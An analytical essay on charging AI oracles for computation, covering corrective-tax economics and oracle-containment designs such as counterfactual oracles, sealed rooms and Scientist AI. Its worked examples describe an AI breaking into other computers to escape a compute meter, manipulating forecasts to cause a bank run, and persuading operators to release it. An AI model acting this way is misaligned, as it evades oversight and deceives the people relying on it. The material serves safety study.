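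Kaplow and Shavell's *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) shows that a tax can correct harm even when the government knows neither the firm's costs nor the exact harm. If the tax at each level of pollution equals the expected harm at that level, the firm, which knows its own costs, makes the same choice as a benevolent dictator who also knew them. The proof assumes that harm is unrelated to the firm's costs. Kaplow and Shavell find this reasonable for pollution, since the effect of a chemical on the human body has little to do with how hard it is to filter out.

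The assumption is much less reasonable for an oracle. Someone planning a poisoning may value the recipe because of the harm it will do. A tax equal to the average harm of chemistry questions would discourage curious students, but the poisoner would still be willing to pay it.

When harm arrives late, the right tax depends on how future losses are weighed against present ones. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of harm in 50 years counts as about $372 today. At 5% it counts as about $87. Two officials who agreed about the harm could therefore set taxes that differed by a factor of about four. Late harm also makes mistakes difficult to correct. Kaplow and Shavell suggest adjusting the tax rate when the government learns that it is wrong, but if the harm takes decades to appear, most of the activity may be over by then.

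When a harm is rare and very large, its expected value depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If each chip-hour has a one in a billion chance of causing it, the right charge is $10,000 per chip-hour, and almost all commercial use of AI would stop. If the chance is one in ten trillion, the right charge is $1, which many customers would hardly notice. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate the probability. The charge should still equal the expected harm, but whoever sets it has to guess the probability.

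The charge also has to allow for benefits to others. Pigou recommended subsidies for activities that help third parties, and the same unit of activity can both help and harm. If a chip-hour does $3 of harm to some outsiders and $5 of good to others, the right tax is minus $2, which is a $2 subsidy. Computation used for mathematics benefits outsiders because anyone can use a published theorem without paying for the computation that produced it.

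### Ten questions that use the same computation

Even if a government knows the average harm exactly, a uniform tax can fail when equal amounts of an activity do unequal harm. For example, ten people might each have one question for an oracle, with every question using the same amount of computation. Nine of the questions are harmless, and their answers are worth 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 140, 160, 180 and 200 to the askers, after paying for the chips. The tenth answer is worth 500 to its asker but does 1,000 of harm to somebody else.

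With no tax, all ten people ask. They gain 1,500 between them and the victim loses 1,000, which leaves society 500 better off. Ideally, only the harmful question would be taxed, at 1,000. The person asking it would then give up, and society's net gain would rise to 1,000.

The average harm is 100 per question, so a government that can meter only computation might charge 100 for each. Four of the harmless questions are worth less than that, so nobody asks them. The harmful question is worth 500 to the tenth person, who pays the tax and asks it anyway. The total falls to 300, which is worse than having no tax. Raising the tax above 500 would stop the harmful question, but it would also stop the other nine. The best uniform tax in this example is anything below 20, which changes nobody's behaviour.

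The outcome depends on who responds to the tax. If the harmful answer were worth only 10 to the person asking, a tax of 15 would deter that person and nobody else, and society would get the full 1,000. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, turned this into a general rule. When a single price has to cover people who do different amounts of harm, the best surcharge is a weighted average of the harms. The weights are the amounts by which each person's demand falls when the price rises:

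t = Σ hᵢ dᵢ / Σ dᵢ,

where hᵢ is the harm that person i does with one more unit, and dᵢ is how much less person i uses when the price rises by one unit. A person who does enormous harm but ignores the price has a weight of zero, because a higher tax would not prevent any of that harm.

Diamond's formula assumes that each person's demand depends only on the price. If people also respond to each other, even the weighted average can give the wrong tax. Struyven (2012), in course notes titled *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, works through Diamond's example of two drivers who get in each other's way. The first driver cares about the toll, and the second cares mainly about traffic. A toll makes the first driver travel less, which reduces traffic, so the second drives more and hurts the first. The best toll here is zero, even though both drivers do harm. Something similar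 could happen with AI if a charge led ordinary customers to use less computation and the spare chips then became cheaper for someone determined to misuse them.

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* (2015), thinks economists overlook this problem because they so often use carbon as their example. A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. He argues that Pigouvian taxes are likely to be the best policy only when the harm hardly varies with its source, as with global pollution, or when officials can easily observe the variation and sort it into categories, as a city does when it charges more for driving at rush hour. By this reasoning, many food taxes would do little for public health, and most taxes on vices raise money without changing behaviour.

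Some of the harm from computation satisfies Fleischer's first condition fairly well. A chip-hour uses a similar amount of electricity whatever the question is, although the pollution from generating that electricity varies from place to place. Harm from the answers does not satisfy the condition, because a recipe for bread and a recipe for poison may take equally long to write. To meet the second condition, an AI company would have to sort questions by danger and charge more for the dangerous ones. That might work, but the sorting would provide most of the protection, and a company that could identify a request for a poison recipe would do better to refuse it than to charge more for it.

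### How much of the gain a proxy can deliver

Uniform taxes are an extreme case, because harm usually has some connection with what the government taxes. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate how much of a tax's benefit is lost when that connection is loose.

The loss from a wrong tax rises with the square of the error. In the chip-hour example, where the right tax is $3, a tax of $2 leads the company to use 100 chip-hours too many, and society loses $50. A tax of $1, which is twice as far off, leads the company to use 200 too many. Each of those does twice as much net damage on average, so society loses $200, four times as much.

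The best tax on a proxy therefore minimizes the sum of squared errors, just as fitting a straight line to data by least squares does. Here the line predicts the harm of each question from the computation it uses. The usual measure of fit, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors around the line to the sum of squared errors around the average. Under the right conditions, R² also measures welfare, so an R² of 0.4 means that the tax on the proxy achieves 40% of the improvement that a perfect tax would bring over charging every question the average harm.

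In the ten-question example, every question uses the same amount of computation, so computation does not predict harm. R² is zero, and a computation charge does no better than a flat fee. If the harmful question instead used ten units of computation and the harmless ones used one unit each, R² would be 1, and the ideal tax would be about 111 per unit, with the first unit free. But if one of the harmless questions also used ten units, perhaps because it required the proof of a difficult theorem, R² would fall to 0.44, and more than half of the benefit would be lost.

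The free first unit matters because the result assumes that the government can combine a rate per unit with a fixed fee or rebate for each question. A charge on computation alone has no fixed part, so it may do worse than R² suggests. R² also measures improvement over a flat tax rather than over no tax, and in the ten-question example the flat tax was worse than none.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. Demand must respond linearly to the tax, and the harm of each question must not depend on the tax. An AI that steals a proof to save on computation violates the second of these conditions. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly people respond to it and to which questions they treat as substitutes. Malicious users who don't care about the price would violate this condition, and R² would then overstate how well the tax works.

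Jacobsen and colleagues applied their method to cars and found that some proxies work much better than others. The US government regulates fuel economy using an outdated laboratory test, but the old ratings predict the newer, more accurate ones with an R² above 0.97, so using the outdated test loses very little. Fuel economy is a much poorer guide to the carbon dioxide that a car emits over its lifetime, with an R² of only 0.29, because some models last for many more miles than others with the same rating. The computation used to answer a question is similarly a poor guide to the harm that results, since much of the harm depends on what people do with the answer.

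If the R² between computation and harm is 0.29, a tax on computation would deliver less than a third of the possible gain. Someone could easily overestimate the benefit of the tax, because an R² of 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, which most people would call respectable. If the estimates of harm contain random errors, however, the measured R² is too low and understates the gain from the tax. For example, when half of the variation in the estimates is noise, a true R² of 0.6 is measured as 0.3.

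Studies of gasoline taxes show how hard it is to judge a proxy, even after decades of measurement. In simulations reported in *Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) found that a tax on gasoline alone could achieve 62% of the gain from a perfect tax on car pollution, and that uniform taxes on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age together could achieve 71%. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* puts the figure for the best gasoline tax at less than a third. There is far less data on how closely harm from AI follows computation.

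Sometimes it is better to penalise the harmful act directly than to tax the activity. *Fiscal and Externality Rationales for Alcohol Taxes* finds that, for small reforms, stiffer penalties for drunk drivers bring larger gains than higher alcohol taxes, even after allowing for the cost of enforcement. An alcohol tax falls on everybody who drinks, including the great majority who do not drive drunk.

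### A price or a limit

When harm rises steeply with the amount of an activity, a hard budget may be safer than a charge. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when this is true. Weitzman's planner has to choose either one price or one quantity before learning what it will cost producers to comply. The advantage of the price is

Δ = σ²B″/2C″² + σ²/2C″.

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, C″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and B″ is how fast marginal benefit changes. Marginal benefit normally falls, so B″ is negative. The price is better if Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

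For a computation charge, the benefit is the harm avoided by using less computation, and the cost is the value of the answers given up. We can rewrite the formula as

Δ = (σ²/2v²)(v − s),

where v is how fast the value of an extra chip-hour falls as the company uses more, and s is how fast the harm from an extra chip-hour rises.

In the chip-hour example, v is $0.01. Suppose the government expects the best level to be 500 chip-hours, where an extra one does $3 of harm, but chip-hours turn out to be worth $1 more or $1 less each to the company than the government thought. If the company is charged $3 per chip-hour, it will use either 600 or 400. Compared with a fixed limit of 500, the charge gains $50 if harm stays at $3 per chip-hour. If each extra chip-hour does a tenth of a cent more harm than the last, the gain falls to $45. If each does ten cents more harm than the last, the 600th does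 about $13 of harm, and the charge is worse than the limit by an average of $450.

Weitzman gives the example of a river that suddenly becomes unfit for swimming when pollution passes a certain level. In an emergency rescue that needs a specific number of aircraft, the government should order that many, because offering a price might bring too few. Weitzman noticed that his formula for the advantage of prices over quantities can take very large negative values much more easily than very large positive ones, and concluded that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument" far more often than quantities can.

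Two extensions of the formula apply to oracles. Having many independent users strengthens the case for a price, because unexpected changes in their use partly cancel out and total use stays predictable. When a single company runs one enormous search, other users don't offset its unexpected changes, which strengthens the case for a limit. The case for a limit is also stronger if the people who most want extra computation are the ones whose extra computation does the most harm, as with the would-be poisoner.

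Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's result depends on using only one tax rate. If harm rises steeply, the tax rate can rise with it. A hard budget is a crude version of such a tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. They see no reason to expect those rates to match the real harm, and they think it is a mistake to prefer limits just because the harm is uncertain or might be large.

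A rising internal charge would take a few lines of code, so Weitzman's reason for ruling out complicated schedules, that they are too hard to draw up and understand, is weak here. Suppose that an AI becomes able to do $1 million of damage somewhere between 600 and 1,600 chip-hours, with every point in that range equally likely. A charge that matched the expected harm would be zero up to 600 chip-hours and $1,000 for each chip-hour in the range. The company in the example never values a chip-hour at more than $10, so it would stop at 600, just as it would under a hard budget of that size.

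The two policies differ only if each further chip-hour is worth more than $1,000 to the company. With the tax, the company then continues and accepts the risk. Kaplow and Shavell would call this the right decision, and it is right if both the $1 million figure and the estimated value of the answer are accurate. People who worry about powerful AI tend to distrust both numbers. They also have to consider whether the AI will respond to the charge as intended, which matters less for a limit that people enforce from outside. For a single run that might do irreversible damage, a hard budget seems safer, with a rising charge below it to discourage waste.

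Anyone can avoid the higher rates of a rising charge by splitting a large task into many small questions. They can avoid a limit on each question in the same way. Kaplow and Shavell discuss a similar difficulty with factories that pollute the same air. Each factory's rate should depend on everyone's total pollution, which nobody knows until the end of the period. An oracle's meter would likewise have to add up all the computation used for a project, no matter who asked the questions.

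### Pricing only what people can measure

Some effects of an activity are much easier to measure than others. Critics of pricing externalities argue that governments fixate on the effects they can calculate and may not even notice the rest. If an AI chatbot sways an election, no one can say what that is worth in dollars, or even whether it was good or bad. If an activity has unmeasured benefits larger than its measured harm, taxing the harm can leave people worse off than no tax would. Defenders accept that this can happen but deny that it makes pricing only some effects a bad idea in general. The critics reply that ignoring most of the effects can be harmful even if those effects are as likely to be good as bad.

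Taxing only the measured harm from computation is better than having no tax unless the unmeasured effects are beneficial on balance and worth at least half of the measured harm. This follows from the rule about squared errors. Let m be the measured harm from a unit of computation and u the unmeasured harm, which is negative if the unmeasured effects are good on balance. The right tax is m + u, so a tax of m is wrong by u, and having no tax is wrong by m + u. The tax of m is therefore better when u² < (m + u)², which for positive m means u > −m/2.

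If each chip-hour does $3 of measured harm and $1 of unmeasured good, the right tax is $2 per chip-hour, and charging $3 is closer to that than charging nothing. If the unmeasured good is $2, the right tax is $1, and charging nothing is closer to that than charging $3.

When u is uncertain, whether to tax the measured harm depends on u's average. If the unmeasured effects average zero, taxing the measured harm is better on average, as the defenders suppose. The critics are right that u may still cause large losses, but without a tax those losses would on average be even larger. Their case is stronger if there is reason to expect the unmeasured effects to be good.

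There may well be such a reason if the charge covers only electricity and hardware. A useful answer can easily be worth more to strangers than half the damage from the power used to produce it. But the average must also include answers that help someone build a weapon, and one of those could outweigh a very large number of useful ones.

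## Which effects of an answer does a computation meter leave uncounted?

A computation meter measures only computation on the hardware it is attached to, from when someone asks a question until the answer appears. It misses computation on other machines or at other times, and much of the harm from an answer comes after the meter has stopped. Charging more for computation would help with a few of these gaps but make others worse.

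### Computation outside the meter

jacobt first sketched the step-penalty design in a forum discussion in 2012, and a critic there asked about hardware that the AI might add for itself. The scoring program could track how much processor time the optimizer used on its own machine, but the critic doubted that anyone could define "extra hardware" formally. If the optimizer got online, it could also break into servers. jacobt's answer was again to keep the machine offline. That may prevent theft, but the charge contributes nothing.

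Charging for computation makes stealing hardware more attractive, just as it makes stealing a proof more attractive. In the earlier worked example, an AI that lost 0.000001 points per step did best by stopping after about 230,000 steps, for an expected score of 0.67. Suppose it could instead use 50,000 metered steps to break into somebody else's computers, then run there unmetered for as long as it liked. It would almost certainly find the right answer and would lose only 0.05 points, for a score of about 0.95.

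Doubling the charge lowers the honest score to 0.48 and the dishonest one to 0.90, so the advantage of breaking in grows from 0.28 to 0.42. A high enough charge would deter the break-in, but the AI would give up honest work first, because honest work stops being worthwhile at a charge of 0.00001 per step and the break-in only at 0.00002. If better security made breaking in take more than 100,000 steps, some charges would deter the theft and still leave honest work worth doing. People have already found AI agents using computing resources that nobody had assigned to them.

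An answer can also move computation elsewhere if it is a program. Suppose a company asks for the best delivery routes in a country, and the AI writes a search program instead of working out the routes itself. Writing the program takes 5,000 steps, and the company then runs it for a month on a hundred machines. An internal charge covers only the 5,000 steps, so raising it gives the AI more reason to leave the work to the customer. A user charge could make the company pay for the month of searching too, if it applied to every chip-hour that anyone used.

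*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* describes a program that meets its specification but contains a "bug" that breaks into computers on the internet and connects them to the optimizer. jacobt thought this very unlikely, because the system rewards only immediate improvements, but worried more about criminals, who could run published code on networks of hijacked computers and would have no reason to keep the charge for computation.

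The meter also leaves out work done before anyone asks a question. jacobt's optimizer may take trillions of steps to improve itself, but the charge for a later question covers only the steps used to answer it. Suppose training a model takes 10 million chip-hours, and the model then answers 10 billion questions at one chip-second each. Training adds 3.6 chip-seconds per answer, more than three times the computation the meter records.

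Raising the charge on answers would encourage developers to train models for longer so that each answer took less computation. Adding a share of the training computation to every customer's bill wouldn't prevent this, because the training is over by then. The charge has to apply during training, when the developer is deciding how long to continue.

### What people do with the answer

Even a meter that counted every step of the computation would not count what happens after the oracle answers. The charge applies only once, but any number of people can copy the answer. If someone pays for a dangerous recipe and posts it online, a million others can read it without using the oracle. Doubling the charge might deter the first person, but a group that wanted the recipe could easily split the bill.

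An answer can also harm people by leaving something out. In a forum discussion of untrustworthy oracles, one commenter imagined a team that asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan contains nothing malicious, but it sets up databases without changing the default passwords. Outsiders copy the team's files, including the oracle, and soon thousands of people are running it without its safeguards. When the team asks what went wrong, the oracle says the mistake was obvious but had nothing to do with curing cancer.

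Another participant replied that the team could keep the oracle offline and carry out the plan on different machines, and argued that ordinary accidents are much easier to prevent than the schemes of a hostile superintelligence. The commenter answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway, so a merely neutral oracle would still be dangerous. A third person compared the problem to giving the steam engineer James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

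A computation charge makes omissions like these more likely. Suppose checking the cancer plan for security problems takes 20,000 steps, at 0.000001 points each. If the scoring covers only the cure, the AI loses 0.02 points by checking and gains nothing. Without a charge, checking would not affect its score. The designers could award points for useful warnings, but then they would have to specify which hazards matter, and that brings back the problem of describing human values.

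### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle might also choose an answer for its effect on the reader. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Any intelligent oracle in that position would give that answer. In the model, the manipulative answer need not be longer or harder to compute than an honest one, so charging for computation might not discourage it.

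An oracle that cares only about accuracy can have a similar problem. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

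f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, produce exactly the probability announced. If the AI announces 30%, readers are reassured and the probability falls to 24.6%. If it announces 75%, they become alarmed and the probability rises to about 77%.

Suppose the newspaper rewards the AI with a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they really believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. Under one common version, the quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces p when the true probability is q expects to score

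2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − p² − (1 − p)².

Announcing a 10% or 90% chance of a run gives an expected score of 0.82. Announcing 60% is just as honest but gives only 0.52, because the outcome is then harder to predict. The AI can beat any honest forecast by announcing that a run is certain. Readers then make a run 94.6% likely, so the forecast is slightly inaccurate, but its expected score is 0.892. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would therefore almost certainly cause a bank run.

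A computation charge hardly affects this choice, because writing "100%" takes no more work than writing "10%". The charge would matter only if finding the manipulative forecast took extra steps. That forecast scores 0.072 points more than an honest 90%, so at a charge of 0.000001 points per step, the AI would give the honest forecast if finding the manipulative one took more than 72,000 extra steps. However, honest forecasts also depend on how readers react, so a charge high enough to stop the AI studying readers would make those forecasts worse too.

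The bank example reflects a general problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast more than an honest one, even when only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, a carefully designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence on the outcome is limited. This approach fails for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

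An AI will exploit its influence only if it compares possible forecasts by the scores they would bring. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that designers could build in this comparison or training could produce it. The paper proposes making several predictors compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense. An outcome that is easier to predict is then easier for all of them, so none gains by bringing it about.

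Even an oracle that gave only honest forecasts would have to choose among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if the oracle gave them. The oracle's choice therefore sets the company's chance of success, and a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own purposes.

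Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however readers narrow it down. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually the interval between the probability with no forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast that the oracle would reach by repeatedly revising its answer. If a bank run had a 30% chance with no forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast was 10%, the oracle would report 10% to 30%.

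That interval leaves out the 90% forecast, which would also come true if the newspaper printed it. Heitzig's second version includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it would run from 10% to 90%, so a worried depositor would learn very little from it.

### Many cheap questions

A constant price per step is indifferent to how people divide up a task. If a task takes c steps and someone splits it into k questions that take c₁, c₂, …, cₖ steps, the total charge is

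λc₁ + λc₂ + … + λcₖ = λc.

Splitting a question into smaller ones saves nothing when every chip-hour has the same price, but it can evade a cap on each question or the higher rates of a rising charge. A customer who wants a search of a million chip-hours and faces a cap of 10,000 can ask for it in a hundred pieces, if the work divides neatly. A price is better than a cap in this respect, because the customer at least pays for the whole million.

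The harm from several answers together may be much greater than the sum of the harms from each. Suppose one answer contains half of a weapon design and another contains the rest. Either half is useless alone, but the two together do 1,000 units of harm. The right tax on the second question is 1,000 if the person asking already has the first half, and zero if not. The computation takes the same number of steps in both cases, so no single price per step is right for both.

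A series of questions can turn an oracle into an agent. In 2019, the forum post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant proposed an idea called "Superintelligent Agents", which was to ask the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, carry out that recommendation, and then ask again. Each question might be short and take little computation to answer, but the whole loop would act in the world much as an agent does.

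### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Since a price on computation leaves the content of answers almost untouched, other designers have tried to change what the oracle gains from them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle has answered, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the forecast. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

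R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can't earn reward by influencing readers, because nobody reads its answer in the cases that determine its reward. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. The state of the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

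The main disadvantage is that the answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. After training, the network predicted profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts, but some error always remained when investors did see them. For a company that would make 6 with no forecast, the network forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 if investors see that forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would come true if investors saw it.

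Heitzig thinks an answer that assumes nobody will read it defeats the purpose of asking, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, and the answer then describes a situation that won't occur. This objection is strong for business forecasts but weak for warnings. People who ask which disasters are coming want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point in favour of what it calls self-negating prophecies.

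Counterfactual oracles also take a lot of work to run. They learn only when an answer is erased, so if one answer in 100 is erased, 1,000 training examples take about 100,000 questions. To find out whether a medical treatment works, the operators must be willing to test it whenever an erasure happens, or the automated system will have nothing to score. The operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning.

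A computation charge would need adjusting to work in this design. If one answer in 100 is erased, a right answer worth 1 point earns only 0.01 points on average, but the charge for each step applies every time. In the earlier worked example, a charge of 0.000001 per step would then lead the AI to do no work. Applying the charge only when the answer is erased restores the original balance between accuracy and computation.

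The oracle can still answer some useful questions under these restrictions. *Contest* describes a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder promises that if an erasure happens, they will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their work. The oracle can then say which team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently. The funder can act on this answer, even though it predicts what would happen if the teams were picked at random.

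Other questions are more dangerous than they look. Another entrant proposed asking for the message that users would write to their past selves a week later if the oracle stayed silent. The entrant then noticed that if a hostile AI took power during that week, it could write the message itself, and the oracle would accurately predict it and deliver it to people in the present. By passing messages back through a chain of oracles, a hostile AI might influence people decades before it existed. One solution from the discussion was to stop using oracles for a week whenever a one-week oracle's answer is erased. The counterfactual design also doesn't stop anyone from misusing an accurate answer.

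### Short answers and sealed rooms

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a short list of answers that its operators believe are safe. With 32 options, an answer carries five bits of information, which leaves little room to manipulate anyone. For example, the list might name 32 companies, with the oracle earning 1 point if the company it picks has the best-performing stock that week and 0 if it has the worst.

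People read these answers, so the oracle can still cause what it predicts. If investors rush to buy whichever stock it names, it can name almost any company and be right. The design works best for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The oracle could also help choose a research team in the previous example, by naming one for the funder to compare with a random rival. But it can't write a proof or design a drug, because no short list of safe answers would contain the proof or the drug.

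Splitting an answer between oracles is a problem here too. Suppose the operators consider five bits safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. An oracle's goal must also be limited to its reward for the current answer, or it could build up such a message over many questions.

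Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to enforce this narrow concern with a physical barrier. Their AI runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types questions and gives rewards. It tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, and the AI gets zero reward for any time left. Its reward is therefore fixed before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would gain it nothing.

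The AI also has to believe this. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and could then try to trick the operator into doing something outside that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising the memory that the AI's theories about the world use, so that, other things being equal, it favours theories that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that tracks events outside the room should need more memory than one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens.

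A penalty on computation may improve safety by shaping what an AI believes, rather than by limiting how long it works on an answer. This argument assumes that dangerous theories need more memory. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing programs on a public set of tests. This is only suggestive, since those environments were far simpler than the world outside a room.

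"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that, under its assumptions, the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human expert, and that a severe enough memory penalty probably removes its incentive to influence the outside world. Both results hold only in the long run, and nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The design also confines the AI's interactions to a sealed room, which rules out tasks that need fresh information or experiments outside.

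The AI also has an incentive to be convincing, and its answers will be correct only if the operator can tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people can discover the mistake and try again. In the next episode, they could ask for the best argument against the previous answer. That argument would also be designed to convince, so checking a single claim might take many episodes. Meanwhile, the operator takes each answer out of the room, and the AI has no more reason to prevent harm outside than to cause it.

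### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that its central component, the Predictor, would be safe. Bengio and colleagues hope to train an oracle that never develops dangerous aims, whereas earlier researchers wanted to contain one that might already have them.

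The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Most of these record that somebody said something, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it was true. If a statement records that a politician called a bank safe, the Predictor treats the remark as evidence about both the bank and the politician. This is meant to prevent it from imitating the goals and deceptions of the people whose writing it learns from. Training rewards the Predictor only for explaining the data, not for what happens after people use its predictions. Observations of those effects can later enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary facts.

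The Predictor can still forecast how people will react to its own answers. If several forecasts would come true, as in the bank example, a separate program chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Heitzig proposes replacing this step with the set-valued answer. Another part of the system has the Predictor estimate how likely an answer is to cause specified kinds of harm, and withholds the answer if it would raise the risk too much.

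The safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling the guardrail that parts of a dangerous plan are harmless. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible Predictors would make such a pattern of errors, and that training has no particular reason to find them. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the true product to be small, but the bound is only as good as the estimates of R and C.

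A computation charge could weaken this design. With more computation, the Predictor is supposed to come closer to the ideal answer and make fewer confident mistakes. It can also improve an estimate by working through possible explanations step by step, which takes longer than answering at once. If the operators charged it for every step, the part of the system that decides what to release might estimate harm more hastily. The operators would do better to exempt safety checks from the charge.

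Scientist AI also leaves several of the gaps open. Its safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the behaviour of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state what converting ordinary text into suitable training statements must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method. Users would also have to accept that the system sometimes refuses to answer.

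*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several. If an agent were about to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the consequences, and a separate program would compare them with fixed limits before allowing the installation. The paper also calls for independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

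## How closely does harm follow computation where both have been measured?

More computation uses more electricity, so a charge for computation should track pollution from power stations more closely than it tracks most other harms. AI companies have also measured electricity use fairly carefully.

### Electricity, carbon and water

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google measured the electricity used to run the Gemini assistant, including cooling and idle spare machines. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. It also evaporated 0.26 millilitres of cooling water and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. The carbon figure is adjusted for Google's clean energy purchases. Without that adjustment, the electricity alone would account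 for about 0.08 grams.

Other figures from 2025 are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but didn't explain the method. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models.

A tax should be based on the mean energy use per request rather than the median, because total pollution depends on the mean. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request to large models. The median request used 0.297 watt-hours, close to the companies' figures, but the mean was 0.797. Chat requests averaged 0.26 watt-hours and "deep problem solving" requests averaged 5.46. The most demanding tenth of requests used about 58% of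 the electricity. Unlike a flat fee per question, a charge on computation would account for this difference.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the energy used by a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which would not be counted by a meter that measures only the computation used to produce answers.

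What would a charge for this energy come to? Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour for their carbon emissions and air pollution. On the average US grid, that is equivalent to about $135 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The charge per question would be tiny:

| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Charge per million requests |
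|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 | $12 |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to Altman | 0.34 | $18 |
| Average request in the simulation | 0.797 | $41 |
| Average deep problem-solving request in the simulation | 5.46 | $284 |

Water would add little. A million median Gemini prompts evaporate 260 litres, so even at $10 per thousand litres the charge would be $2.60.

Heavy users would hardly notice the tax either. Garland and Heneghan estimate that AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students takes 17.3 megawatt-hours a year. The tax on that would be about $900. The software developer Simon Willison passes on a heavy coding-agent user's estimate that a day's work equals about 4,400 typical queries and uses $15 to $20 worth of tokens. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, the tax would add about seven cents.

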